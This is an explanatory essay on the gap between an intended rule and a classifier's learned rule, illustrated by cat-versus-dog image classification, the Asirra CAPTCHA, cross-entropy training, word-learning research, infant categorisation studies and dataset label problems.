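# Why "sort dogs from cats" is easy to say and hard to specify to a machine learning system

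## The task, and how a machine is taught it

Image classification means assigning a picture to one category from a fixed set, and a program that does this is called a classifier. Engineers mostly stopped writing the rules for these programs by hand some time ago. Instead, they train the classifier on example pictures that people have already labeled with the right category, a method called supervised learning. Telling photographs of dogs from photographs of cats is a standard exercise in the field, and it is about the simplest example of a general difficulty. The way of sorting that the person setting the task has in mind is the intended rule, and the way of sorting that the trained classifier computes is the learned rule. These two rules can differ even if they agree on every photograph that anyone has checked.

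### Twelve photographs

In 2007, a team at Microsoft Research and the pet-adoption site Petfinder built a security test that relied on people being much better than machines at telling cats from dogs. In the test, called Asirra, users saw 12 photographs of cats and dogs and had to pick out the cats. It was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, such as those that open thousands of email accounts to send spam. People could solve it 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds, according to *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007).

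The choice of animals was deliberate. An earlier, similar puzzle had asked users to pick out the attractive people, and opinions on that differ between cultures. Pet photographs had "ground truth", Douceur said in an interview for The Spokesman-Review's *Find the Felines*. Animal shelter staff had already recorded whether each animal was a cat or a dog, and few people would dispute their answers. So if a machine has trouble with this task, a vague goal is unlikely to be the reason.

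Asirra's makers tried a classifier based on colour histograms (counts of how much of each colour a picture contains). It got 56.9% of single pictures right, where a coin toss gets 50%. They had also surveyed the research literature and consulted Microsoft's vision experts. *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* (Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez, 2009) quotes their conclusion that anything better than 60% would be difficult without a significant advance in the state of the art.

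A program that classifies 60% of pictures correctly is almost useless against Asirra, because it has to get all 12 right. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of passing is its accuracy raised to the 12th power. On average, guessing passes once in 4,096 attempts, and a 60% classifier once in 459.

The 60% barrier lasted a few months. By March 2008 Philippe Golle, of the Palo Alto Research Center, had a classifier that was right on 82.7% of Asirra's pictures, which he described in Golle (2008), *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*. For 12 pictures that gives

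$$0.827^{12} \approx 0.10$$

or about one pass in ten attempts. (Golle's own figure is 10.3%; the small difference is what one would expect from rounding the accuracy.) One in ten sounds like a bad score, but a program can try again all day, and Golle advised websites not to deploy Asirra without further safeguards.

His method was fairly simple. He collected 13,000 Asirra pictures, about 1% of which showed no recognisable animal or showed a cat and a dog together. For colour, he cut each picture into a grid of cells and noted, for each cell and each band of colour, whether at least one pixel of that colour was present. A classifier working from these notes alone reached 77.1%. For texture, he took a stock of small tiles, five pixels by five, and measured how closely each picture matched each tile, which gave 80.4%. The two together gave 82.7%. Properties of the input that a rule can use,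 such as these, are features, and it is worth noticing that none of Golle's features describes an ear or a muzzle. (Hernandez-Castro and colleagues beat chance with even less, the size of the image file.)

A little later, in 2012, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues used features that do describe parts of the animal. In *Cats and Dogs*, they built one detector for cat faces and another for dog faces, trained them on a separate collection of pet photographs, and tested them on 24,990 Asirra pictures. They classified 92.9% correctly, enough to pass the 12-picture test on about 42% of attempts.

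Then Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, ran a contest on Asirra pictures from 25 September 2013 to 1 February 2014. Within about two weeks someone had posted a score of 96.7%, while the next best entry stood at 85.7%. *Kaggle Contest Aims to Separate Cats from Dogs* (Lopez, 2013) noted that the gap raised questions about the leader's methods. The suspicion may have been fair, but such accuracy soon proved possible. *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (KDnuggets, 2014) reported that Pierre Sermanet won with 98.9% correct, using a neural network of a kind explained below. A program that accurate would pass Asirra on nearly nine attempts in ten, so the significant advance that Asirra's makers had named as the condition had arrived in less than seven years.

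### How training works

Golle chose his features by hand and used training to set how much each should count. Sermanet's network learned both its features and how much each should count. Both classifiers got their rule from labelled examples, through broadly the same procedure. Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, describes this procedure as searching over possible programs instead of writing one.

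A computer stores a photograph as a grid of dots, or pixels, with three numbers for each pixel giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Golle's pictures measured 250 pixels by 250, so each one is a list of 187,500 numbers. A classifier that works directly on pixels has no other information about the animal.

The classifier turns this list into a score by arithmetic. In the simplest version it multiplies every number $x_j$ in the list by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results, along with one constant $b$:

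$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{187500}\,x_{187500} + b$$

The weights and the constant are the classifier's parameters. Their values determine the score any picture gets, so different values give a different rule. A neural network repeats this operation in layers. It computes many weighted sums of the input, replaces the negative ones with zero (or applies some other simple nonlinear function), and then computes weighted sums of the results. Cotra's toy example turns three input numbers into two intermediate values and then two outputs, which requires ten weights. With 187,500 input numbers and the same two intermediate values, the first layer alone would need 375,000 weights.

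A score can be any number, so the classifier squeezes it into a probability. With two categories the usual formula is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to "dog". A score of zero gives 0.5. Large positive scores give values near 1, and large negative ones give values near 0. If $p$ is above one half the classifier's answer is "dog", otherwise "cat", and the probability it attaches to the answer it returns is its confidence.

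In this procedure, the labels determine which answers are right. A label is the category someone has attached to a training picture, and the computer stores it only as a number. In the copy of the Asirra pictures on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, a cat is 0 and a dog is 1.

Training needs a single number for how far the outputs are from the labels, and this number is the loss. An obvious candidate is the share of wrong answers. It works badly for the purpose, because a tiny change to one weight will usually leave every answer as it was, and so the share of errors gives no hint about which way to move. The usual choice is average cross-entropy, which does respond to tiny changes. For $N$ pictures, with $y_i$ as the label of picture $i$ and $p_i$ as the probability of "dog" that the classifier gives it,

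$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

For any one picture, either $y_i$ or $1-y_i$ is zero, so one of the formula's two terms drops out, leaving minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled category.

Take two pictures. The first has the label "dog", and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. Its contribution is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. The second has the label "cat", but the classifier gives "dog" 0.6 and therefore "cat" only 0.4, which is a wrong answer, and its contribution is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.916$. The loss is the average:

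$$L = \frac{0.105 + 0.916}{2} \approx 0.51$$

A classifier that gave 0.5 to everything would have a loss of 0.69, so this one does somewhat better. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If this classifier had given "dog" a probability of 0.99 on the cat picture, that picture alone would have contributed 4.6.

The parameters start at random values, and the first answers are no better than guesses. Gradient descent then improves them. For each parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly while all the others stayed put. This slope, taken for all the parameters together, is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

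$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. For the simple one-layer classifier and the two pictures above, the slope for the weight on pixel value $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(0.9-1)\,x_{1j} + (0.6-0)\,x_{2j}\Big]$$

Each bracketed difference is a probability minus a label, and the difference for the picture the classifier got wrong is six times the size of the difference for the one it got right. If the brightness at this spot, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2 in the dog picture and 0.8 in the cat picture, the slope is 0.23. Because the slope is positive, the weight goes down a little, and brightness at that spot counts a little less towards "dog". The calculation is the same whether the spot is on an ear or on the carpet.

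The computer does this for every weight at once, then repeats the process with new batches of pictures many thousands of times. In a network with several layers, the slopes take more work to find, but they are used in the same way. The technique for finding them, backpropagation, starts from the output and goes back layer by layer. Training stops when the loss is no longer falling much, or when some other check suggests that more training would not help.

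A low loss on the training pictures does not by itself show that a classifier will do well on others, because a network with enough parameters can in effect store the answers to the pictures it trained on. So before training, someone sets aside part of the labelled pictures as a held-out test, and gradient descent never uses them. After training, the classifier labels them once, with its parameters frozen, and the share it gets right is its test accuracy. Golle divided 10,000 pictures into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been the test once, and averaged the five results. Kaggle supplied 25,000 pictures for training and kept a further 12,500 for the test, according to FastML's *Classifying images with a pre-trained deep network*, a post on a machine learning blog.

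Those held-out pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the accuracies above measure performance on photographs of that sort. A good score of this kind can mislead, and a separate section explains why.

Sermanet's network, OverFeat, had already been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with about a thousand categories. Such prior training has since become ordinary practice. FastML tried OverFeat on the contest pictures without training it further. Shown a kitten, it gave 0.77 to "Egyptian cat" and 0.15 to "tabby". When FastML counted any breed of cat as "cat" and any breed of dog as "dog", the network was right on 86.5% of the pictures. For about 700 of them, its top answer was neither a cat nor a dog. Some of these answers were similar animals, such as a ferret or a weasel, and others were objects, such as a wallet or a lens cap.

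A person sorting pets would not answer "lens cap", even with a lens cap in the picture, because they know the question. OverFeat had a thousand categories to choose from and no information that only two kinds of answer were wanted. The remedy in the contest was a second round of training on cat and dog labels. *Yesterday a kaggler, today a Kaggle master* describes how FastML took the values from the layer just before OverFeat's output, combined them with those from a similar network, and trained fairly simple classifiers on them. FastML came eighth out of 215. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* later described the same approach with better tools. Once a pre-trained network had processed the pictures, fitting the final classifier took 36 seconds. It scored 98.89%, though on a quarter of the training pictures that Microsoft had set aside, not on Kaggle's own test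 set.

A web user who met Asirra in 2007 read a one-line instruction and saw no worked examples, whereas a classifier in the contest had only worked examples, 25,000 of them. Every quantity in its training is a pixel value, a parameter, a score, a probability, a label or a loss. The public Asirra pictures came in two folders named "cat" and "dog", but a program turns those names into 0 and 1 before training begins. Renaming the folders "left" and "right" would change none of the numbers in the computation and would produce the same classifier. The sentence "sort dogs from cats" guided the people who gathered and labeled the pictures, but training uses the labels and the loss in its place.

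## Why the sentence is enough for a person but cannot be written out as a rule

A person told to "sort dogs from cats" can start at once because they already know what both nouns mean. Hardly anyone learned those nouns from a definition. Small children learn them mostly by hearing others name the animals around them, so they also start from labelled examples. A child needs very few, whereas the Kaggle contest supplied 25,000, and how people learn from so few examples is an old question in philosophy and psychology.

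### Pointing at a rabbit

The best-known version of this difficulty comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs by, and a speaker says "gavagai". The natural guess is "rabbit", but the word could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't settle it, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine drew the much stronger conclusion that there may be no fact about which translation is right, but the difficulty in sorting pets depends only on the weaker point that a single example fits endlessly many meanings.

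Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, restate the problem using the word "dog". A child hears it as Max, a Dalmatian, runs past. The word might cover all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals, only Max, anything with spots, anything that runs, the front half of a dog, or every dog plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Yet children of two or three usually get such words roughly right, often after a few examples and without anyone listing the things that are not dogs.

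Part of the explanation is that children don't treat all these meanings as equally likely. In the experiments that Xu and Tenenbaum review, three-year-olds took a new word to name a whole object rather than a conspicuous part of it. When they learned a made-up word for a German shepherd, they preferred to extend it to a poodle rather than a bone. Two-year-olds went by shape more than by colour, size or texture. Children also pay attention to the speaker. If an adult looks into a bucket and says "Look, a fep!" while an 18-month-old is looking at something else, the child follows the adult's gaze and takes the word to mean whatever is in the bucket.

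Preferences like these dispose of the front half of the dog and the Lone Ranger's horse. They leave "Dalmatian", "dog", "mammal" and "animal", which are all perfectly ordinary things for a word to mean, and Max is an example of every one of them. Xu and Tenenbaum's answer is that learners weigh the remaining candidates by probability, using Bayes' rule:

$$p(h \mid X) \propto p(X \mid h)\,p(h)$$

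Here $h$ is a candidate meaning and $X$ is the set of examples so far. The prior, $p(h)$, is how plausible the meaning was before any examples. The likelihood, $p(X \mid h)$, is how probable these particular examples would be if $h$ were the true meaning. If the examples are random draws from the things the word covers, then for $n$ examples

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}$$

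as long as every example falls under $h$, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. It favours small categories, and it favours them much more strongly as examples accumulate.

Suppose the world contains 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians. The likelihood of being shown a particular Dalmatian is 1/10 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 1/100 if it means "dog", a ratio of 10 to 1. After three Dalmatians, the likelihoods are 1/1,000 and 1/1,000,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. All three examples are still consistent with "dog", since Dalmatians are dogs, but three in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word covered every breed.

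The prior can change which meaning is more probable. Suppose the learner starts out believing that a new word is 20 times as likely to mean "dog" as "Dalmatian", because people talk about dogs far more than about particular breeds. After one example, "dog" is still twice as likely, but after three, "Dalmatian" is 50 times as likely. If one of the three had been a terrier, the likelihood of "Dalmatian" would have dropped to zero.

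Xu and Tenenbaum tested this on 22 adults, who helped a puppet pick out "feps" and other things with made-up names from 24 pictures. They then tested three- and four-year-olds with toys. In the second of two experiments with children, the experimenter named a single example three times, so that children who saw one object heard the word as often as children who saw three. The percentages below are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles, but the heading uses the animal case.

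| Learners | Examples | Chose others of the same breed | Chose other dogs | Chose other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults | Three of one breed | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children | One | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children | Three of one breed | 94% | 6% | 0% |

Both groups narrowed the word's meaning sharply after three similar examples, as the model predicts. The children were much less inclined than the adults to conclude from one example that the word meant "dog", and Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that the adults' habit may come from experience with how people use words.

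*Learning words in space and time* (Spencer, Perone and colleagues, 2011) examines the mechanisms behind the effect and challenges the structured-inference explanation with one that stresses attention and memory. An unpublished replication by Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) found the effect whether people saw the three examples together or one after another, which partly contradicts Spencer and colleagues. The narrowing therefore seems fairly well established, but the reason for it is less certain.

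Evidence also suggests that people consider where an example came from. An earlier experiment found that learners generalise more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher presents the example than when it comes from someone who doesn't know the category. Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* and found the same tendency overall, but smaller. A classifier receives a picture and a label, and its loss does not represent why anyone chose that picture.

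One consequence of the model bears on machines directly. Imagine a learner with no preferences, who gives the same prior to every possible collection of things. Three Dalmatians turn up. The collection containing exactly those three has a likelihood of $(1/3)^3$, or 1/27, which beats the 1/1,000 for all Dalmatians by 37 to 1. The same thing happens with any set of examples, so this learner would never apply a word to anything new. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out, generalising at all requires a learner to treat most logically possible meanings as more or less out of the question from the start. (What a neural network prefers is the subject of a later section.)

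### The same pictures, at three months and at thirty years

Infants of three or four months make a useful comparison because they have seen few cats and dogs and cannot follow an instruction. They tend to look longer at things that are new to them, and psychologists use this to work out what an infant groups together. In *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993) showed each infant 12 photographs of cats or 12 of dogs, two at a time, and then a new cat next to a new dog. An infant who had been shown cats, and had formed a category that left dogs out, should look longer at the dog.

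Infants who had seen cats spent 65% of their looking time on the new dog, but infants who had seen dogs divided their time evenly between the dog and the cat. Their category for dogs apparently included cats. Infants who had seen no earlier pictures looked at both animals equally, which counts against a general liking for dogs as the explanation. Each group had only 12 infants, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

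Quinn and colleagues noticed that the dogs in their study varied more than the cats, as dogs generally do. When they showed two further groups of infants a less varied selection of dogs, both groups looked longer at the new cat (63% and 65% of the time). In *Development of Exclusivity in Perceptually Based Categories of Young Infants*, Eimas, Quinn and Cowan (1994) found that infants' category for cats also differed from the adult one. It excluded dogs but included lionesses until the researchers changed how they familiarised the infants with the animals.

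Mareschal, French and Quinn (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, offered a more exact explanation, based on a small neural network. The network learned to reproduce its input, so it needed no labels, and a large error on a new picture stood for a long look. The input was ten measurements from each photograph, such as leg length, ear length and the distance between the eyes. In the 1993 pictures, most of the cats' measurements fell within the dogs' range, so most of the cats could have been dogs, judging by these measurements alone. Most of the dogs' measurements fell outside the cats' range.

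If that explanation is right, a different choice of pictures should reverse the result. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004) tested this in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*. They chose similar breeds of dog and very different breeds of cat, and slightly altered some images, so that the dogs' measurements now fell within the cats' range. Infants who had seen these dogs spent 73% of their time looking at the new cat, while those who had seen the cats showed no reliable preference.

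Then French and colleagues picked a set of pictures in which the two ranges barely overlapped, although the dogs still varied more than the cats. This time both groups looked longer at the animal they hadn't seen before (61% and 63%). So the dogs' greater variety contributed to the original result by putting the cats' measurements inside the dogs' range, and was not enough on its own.

These were all ordinary pictures of cats and dogs. As a check, French and colleagues gave ten adults two sets of 36 pictures and asked them to sort each set into two categories, without telling them the categories were cats and dogs. All ten chose cats and dogs. In each set, nine sorted every picture correctly and one made a single mistake.

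The infants and adults looked at the same photographs, so the difference must come from the viewers. (French and colleagues allow that infants might have some knowledge of cats and dogs that this task did not reveal.) An untrained classifier is closer to the infant's position than to the adult's, but it has a large advantage over the infants because it gets labelled examples of both animals, while they saw only one kind before the test.

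### What makes it a cat

A sorting instruction depends on the things in the pile as well as on the hearer. In a thought experiment well known in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, a worker sorts "bleggs", which are blue and egg-shaped, from "rubes", which are red cubes. Some bleggs are purple, or even red, and a few rubes have fur. The worker can still sort these, because most of the objects fall into two clusters that differ in several ways, and a red blegg is like the other bleggs in everything except its colour.

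If the objects shaded gradually from blue eggs into red cubes, any cut-off the worker chose would be arbitrary, and knowing which side of it an object was on would tell the worker little else about the object. The instruction to sort bleggs from rubes makes sense only if nearly all the objects fall into two clusters. "Sort dogs from cats" easily meets this condition. No animals are halfway between the two, and knowing that something is a dog lets people predict a great deal about its voice, diet and habits.

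Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, argued that what such words mean depends even more on the world. In 1962 he asked readers to suppose people discovered that cats had always been robots controlled from Mars. He thought people should then say that cats are robots, not that there had never been any cats. On the view he later built around such examples, "cat" refers to whatever kind of thing people have been calling cats, and speakers can use the word correctly without knowing what makes something a member of that kind. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he said the two words still referred to different trees when he used them, because other people could tell the trees apart.

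Not everyone shares Putnam's intuition about the robots, and many philosophers of biology doubt that a species has a single hidden nature that could fix what its name refers to. Still, his view fits how people treat hard cases. A hairless cat with three legs is still a cat. If a photograph shows a dark shape asleep under a blanket, there is a right answer about what it is, even if nobody can tell from the picture. The shelter staff behind Asirra's labels could check the animal itself. A list of typical features helps people find cats, but on Putnam's account it is not what the word means.

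The goal makes sense because the animals themselves fall into clusters, but those clusters need not show up in every set of measurements. On the ten measurements that French and colleagues used, most of the cats in the 1993 pictures were mixed in with the dogs. Raw pixel values are much worse at separating the two. The pixel values of a picture of a black dog on a red sofa will probably be closer to those of a black cat on the same sofa than to those of a white dog in the snow.

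### Writing it down

Suppose a programmer ignores all this and writes a definition anyway: a cat is an animal with pointed ears, whiskers and retractable claws.

Pointed ears, whiskers and retractable claws don't reliably separate cats from dogs in photographs. German shepherds and huskies have pointed ears, and Scottish Fold cats don't. Dogs have whiskers too, and in a photograph 250 pixels wide a whisker may be thinner than a pixel. Retractable claws are the best zoological distinction of the three, but they are out of sight when retracted. When a cat sleeps with its face under its tail, none of these features is visible, yet people still call it a cat without hesitating. The programmer could add a rule that dogs have long muzzles, but pugs have short ones.

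Research on infants suggests which features might improve the list. *Perceptual Cues That Permit Categorical Differentiation of Animal Species by Infants* (Quinn and Eimas, 1996) reports eight experiments showing that the features of the face and the outline of the head were necessary and sufficient for three- and four-month-olds to form a category of cats that excluded dogs. A programmer would know from this to look at the head, but would still need to describe what to look for in terms a computer can check. French and colleagues' network could use ear length only because the researchers had measured the ears for it, so it never had to find an ear itself.

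Finding an ear in a grid of numbers is a surprisingly nasty problem. An ear has an outline, and an outline is usually a place where brightness changes abruptly. So the programmer might begin by marking an edge wherever two neighbouring pixels differ by enough:

$$|x_{r,c} - x_{r,c+1}| > 0.3$$

where $x_{r,c}$ is the brightness, from 0 to 1, of the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$. The bars around the difference are there so that the test works for a black cat against a white wall and also for a white cat against a dark one. But a tabby's ear against a wooden floor may differ from it by only 0.1, and then the outline disappears, while the stripes on the tabby's forehead produce plenty of edges that belong to no outline at all. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would recover the ear and also pick up the grain of the wood.

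If the edges come out well, the next step is to look for two that meet in a point. If the ear fits in a square of 40 by 40 pixels, that square could be in any of 211 × 211, or 44,521, places in the picture, before the programmer allows for larger ears, tilted heads or ears seen from the side. Many of the points found will be corners of cushions. To exclude these, the rule has to require that an ear be attached to a head, and then "head" needs a definition in pixel values too.

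People who can sort the pictures perfectly are not much help in writing out the rule. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was that a person can recognize a familiar face among a great many others but usually can't say how. Similarly, someone who has just sorted pictures of pets might give pointed ears as the reason for calling one a cat. But the same person put the husky, which also has pointed ears, with the dogs, so pointed ears can't be the whole rule.

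The builders of the better classifiers avoided this problem. Parkhi and colleagues trained their cat-face detector. Sermanet's winning network is, in a sense, a very good written rule for telling dogs from cats in pixel values, but nobody composed it, and its weights don't read as a definition.

One compromise is to write the top level of the definition by hand and let a network learn what its words refer to. In such a neuro-symbolic system, the programmer would supply "a cat has pointed ears and whiskers" as a logical formula, and the network would learn what ears and whiskers look like. Quine's problem returns if the only labels are for the final answer. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum. If the label is 10, nine different pairs fit it, from 1 and 9 to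 9 and 1. A network could read every such pair as 8 and 2, get the sum right each time, and never learn to read the digits. A cat classifier could likewise identify cats correctly while using its "whiskers" concept to detect something else.

Galván-López and colleagues' remedy is to give the network one labelled picture of each digit. With these, their method identified 96% of the digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method without them. On small sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%. These tasks are simpler than sorting dogs from cats, and ears vary more than the digit 8 does. Still, the improvement came from examples, so even with the logic written out in full, someone has to label some pictures.

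The evidence suggests that "sort dogs from cats" is a clear instruction. If it were vague, people who understood it would disagree about what it requires, or wouldn't know. That hardly ever happened with Asirra, and the ten adults in French and colleagues' check agreed on almost every picture without any instruction. The difficulty is in translating the instruction for a program, which works on brightness values. People think in terms of dogs, ears and heads, and no one knows how to define those in terms of brightness values.

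If that is the right diagnosis, some obvious remedies won't work. More careful wording produces a longer English sentence, which still has to be translated. Better cameras don't help much either, because even with a complete record of every atom in the room, someone would have to specify which arrangements of atoms count as cats. A programmer could ask the machine to find out what people mean by "dog", but that request is also in English and has to be translated before a program can act on it. A training method is one attempt at translating that request, and it may be a bad one.

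The diagnosis has limits. The task is somewhat vague at the edges (a wolf, say, or a picture with both a cat and a dog in it), and many goals people care about are much vaguer. Translating the sentence for a program would also be much easier if the program already divided the world up roughly as people do. Whether a trained network does this depends on the network, so arguing about the meaning of "dog" won't settle it.

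## What labelled photographs say about the goal, and what they leave out

When labelled photographs replace the instruction "sort dogs from cats", a learner can find out about the goal only from the photographs and their labels. People collected those photographs, usually for reasons unrelated to machine learning, and some of those reasons affect what a classifier learns from them.

### Photographs of animals that need a home

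Staff at American animal shelters labelled Asirra's pictures when they listed animals for adoption. According to Hugging Face's description of the data, each label is the pet category they selected for the listing, so it records which kind of animal was up for adoption. That is nearly always the animal in the picture, but a photo of a cat next to a dog would still have a single category.

The pictures also went through several rounds of selection. Shelters presumably posted photographs that made their animals look appealing. According to Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, Asirra's developers then tried to exclude pictures that would be hard to classify, such as those with more than one pet. Kaggle received a subset of the remaining pictures. The copy on Hugging Face omits another 1,738 files because they are corrupted.

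Each of these steps was sensible, but together they produced a collection of mostly American shelter pets, each photographed alone by someone who wanted to show it off. A person browsing the collection would soon guess where it came from and would not conclude that all cats live in shelters, but a classifier gets no information about the pictures left out.

### Pictures that fit neither label

About 130 of Golle's pictures, or 1%, still showed both animals or no recognisable one. He needed a third category, "other", for these, but the contest data has only the labels 0 and 1. The classifier can't give a third answer either. Its probabilities for "dog" and "cat" always add up to one, so it gives a picture of an empty sofa some probability of being a dog.

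Someone sorting pictures by hand would run into such cases too, and would usually know what to do or whom to ask:

- A wolf is closely related to dogs, so a person forced to choose would probably put it with them. Most people would first ask why there was a wolf in the pile.
- A stuffed toy dog doesn't belong in a shelter's records, but it might belong in a picture book that teaches children the word "dog".
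- A drawing of a cat raises the same question, and the answer again depends on what the sorting is for.
- A picture with both animals can't go in either pile without misleading someone, so a person would set it aside or make a copy.
- A picture with neither animal is probably there by mistake.

People can't settle all of these cases from the sentence alone, so they fill in the rest from what they know about the purpose. A classifier trained on two labels will still assign "dog" or "cat" to every one of them, and its label for the wolf will depend on whatever rule it learned from pets.

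An obvious fix is to add such pictures to the training set, but then someone has to decide how to label them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe relabelling 50,000 pictures from ImageNet. Their annotators kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and the team had to invent a policy partway through. A toy or drawing now keeps the label of the thing it depicts and gets an extra mark, "rendition", so a drawn tabby counts as a tabby. Refusing to count toys and drawings would be reasonable for cats, but it would have emptied ImageNet's triceratops category, because there are no photographs of live triceratops.

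### Every mistake counts the same

The loss is an average over $N$ pictures, so each picture has the same weight, $1/N$. It penalises a confident mistake more than a less confident one, but the penalty doesn't depend on what the mistake would lead to.

Suppose a shelter uses the classifier to send new arrivals to the kennels or the cattery. A dog in the cattery is a nuisance and frightens the cats, whereas a cat in the kennels may be killed. Any volunteer would see this and would put a doubtful animal with the cats until someone had checked. The programmer can build the same caution into the loss by multiplying the penalty on cat pictures by some number $c$:

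$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i \ln p_i + c\,(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Take a group of pictures that look alike to the classifier, of which a share $q$ are dogs. Setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that the best probability of "dog" to give them all is

$$p = \frac{q}{q + c\,(1-q)}$$

If 80% of them are dogs and $c$ is 1, as in the ordinary loss, this gives 0.8 and the answer is "dog". If $c$ is 10, it gives 0.29 and the answer is "cat". The photographs and labels are the same in both cases. Someone chose the 10 by judging how much worse one mistake is than the other, and no collection of pet photographs contains that number.

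Test accuracy has the same limitation. On ImageNet, mistaking one terrier for a similar terrier lowers a network's accuracy as much as calling it a teapot. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had people judge networks' wrong answers and found that more accurate networks also made fewer mistakes that people considered blatant. This suggests that networks can get better at avoiding such mistakes without anyone giving them extra weight. But a mistake that looks natural can still do harm. A long-haired cat mistaken for a small fluffy dog is in as much danger in the kennels as a cat that looks nothing like a dog.

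### Telling dogs from cats by file size

The labels also carry information that nobody meant to include. In 2009, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues tried to classify Asirra's pictures without looking at them. They downloaded the public collection of about 25,000 files, divided equally between cats and dogs, discarded two corrupt files, and ran the other 24,998 through ENT, a program that checks whether a sequence of bytes looks random. ENT calculates statistics such as the average byte value and how far the file could be compressed, without turning the bytes back into a picture.

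They gave these statistics, the file sizes and the labels to a standard program that learns decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. The resulting tree had just one question. It labelled files larger than 32,137 bytes "dog" and all others "cat".

Of the 9,000 files above that size, 61% were dogs. Of the 15,998 at or below it, 56% were cats. Overall, the rule was right on 57.8% of pictures held back from training. Over so many pictures, that is roughly 25 standard errors better than a coin toss, so luck can't explain it. The rule would pass a 12-picture Asirra test about once in 720 attempts, nearly six times as often as guessing.

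Asirra's makers could presumably have made the files the same size, so Hernandez-Castro and colleagues removed file size and trained the program again. It now needed a much larger tree, built from three other byte statistics, but it still got 56.9%, as much as Asirra's makers had got from colour histograms. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues then also removed the most informative remaining statistic, a measure of how unevenly the file uses the possible byte values. With a different learning method, the rest still gave 54.2%.

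Hernandez-Castro and colleagues found something similar in HumanAuth, another CAPTCHA, which asks users to pick out pictures of nature. Using byte statistics, they classified 77.9% of its 113 pictures correctly, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 60.2%. HumanAuth can also stamp a logo at a random position on each picture, to stop attackers from recognising pictures they have seen before. When the researchers generated 20,000 stamped versions, their best classifier reached 92.7%, which they attributed to repetition. With so few originals, a held-out picture was nearly always a near-copy of one used in training, so the score is weak evidence of how well the classifier would do on new pictures of nature.

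We can only guess why the dog photographs have larger files. The usual compression for photographs saves much less space on fine detail than on smooth areas, so perhaps people photograph dogs outdoors, on grass or gravel, more often than cats. A neural network receives the pixels and not the file size, but if this guess is right, it could use the grass in the pixels to tell dogs from cats.

Whatever the cause, the labels correlate with any difference between how people photographed dogs and how they photographed cats. The file-size rule would still work even if all 24,998 labels were correct. Nothing in the data indicates that muzzles are part of what people meant by the labels and that file size is an accident of how they made the collection.

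### Checking ImageNet's labels

Asirra's labels are probably very good, because the people who chose them had met the animals. Most large collections have no such advantage.

ImageNet's makers started with a list of category names and searched for each one on several search engines, often also searching with the name of a broader category added, as in "whippet dog". The category they had searched for became the picture's proposed label. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then saw a grid of results and selected the pictures that contained a whippet. The instructions told them to ignore clutter. As Tsipras and colleagues point out, the workers never chose between labels and didn't know what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a worker who sees only one breed's name has little reason to reject a picture of another breed.

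*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introductory brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a task much like sorting dogs from cats as its example of an easy one. It says that a designer can fairly easily describe precisely which CAPTCHA tiles contain a traffic light. That is true compared with most things people want from machines. But ImageNet's workers answered the same kind of question, and several research teams have since checked how well it worked.

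Tsipras and colleagues selected 10,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each category. They collected candidate labels from ten trained networks, had workers discard the unlikely ones, and then asked other workers to label every distinct object and pick the main one. In 2,156 pictures there were at least two objects from ImageNet's categories. In 650 of those, most workers picked a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. This was partly because of how the original project had asked workers about labels. When workers judged labels one at a time, as in that project, they accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of pictures. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the options side by side.

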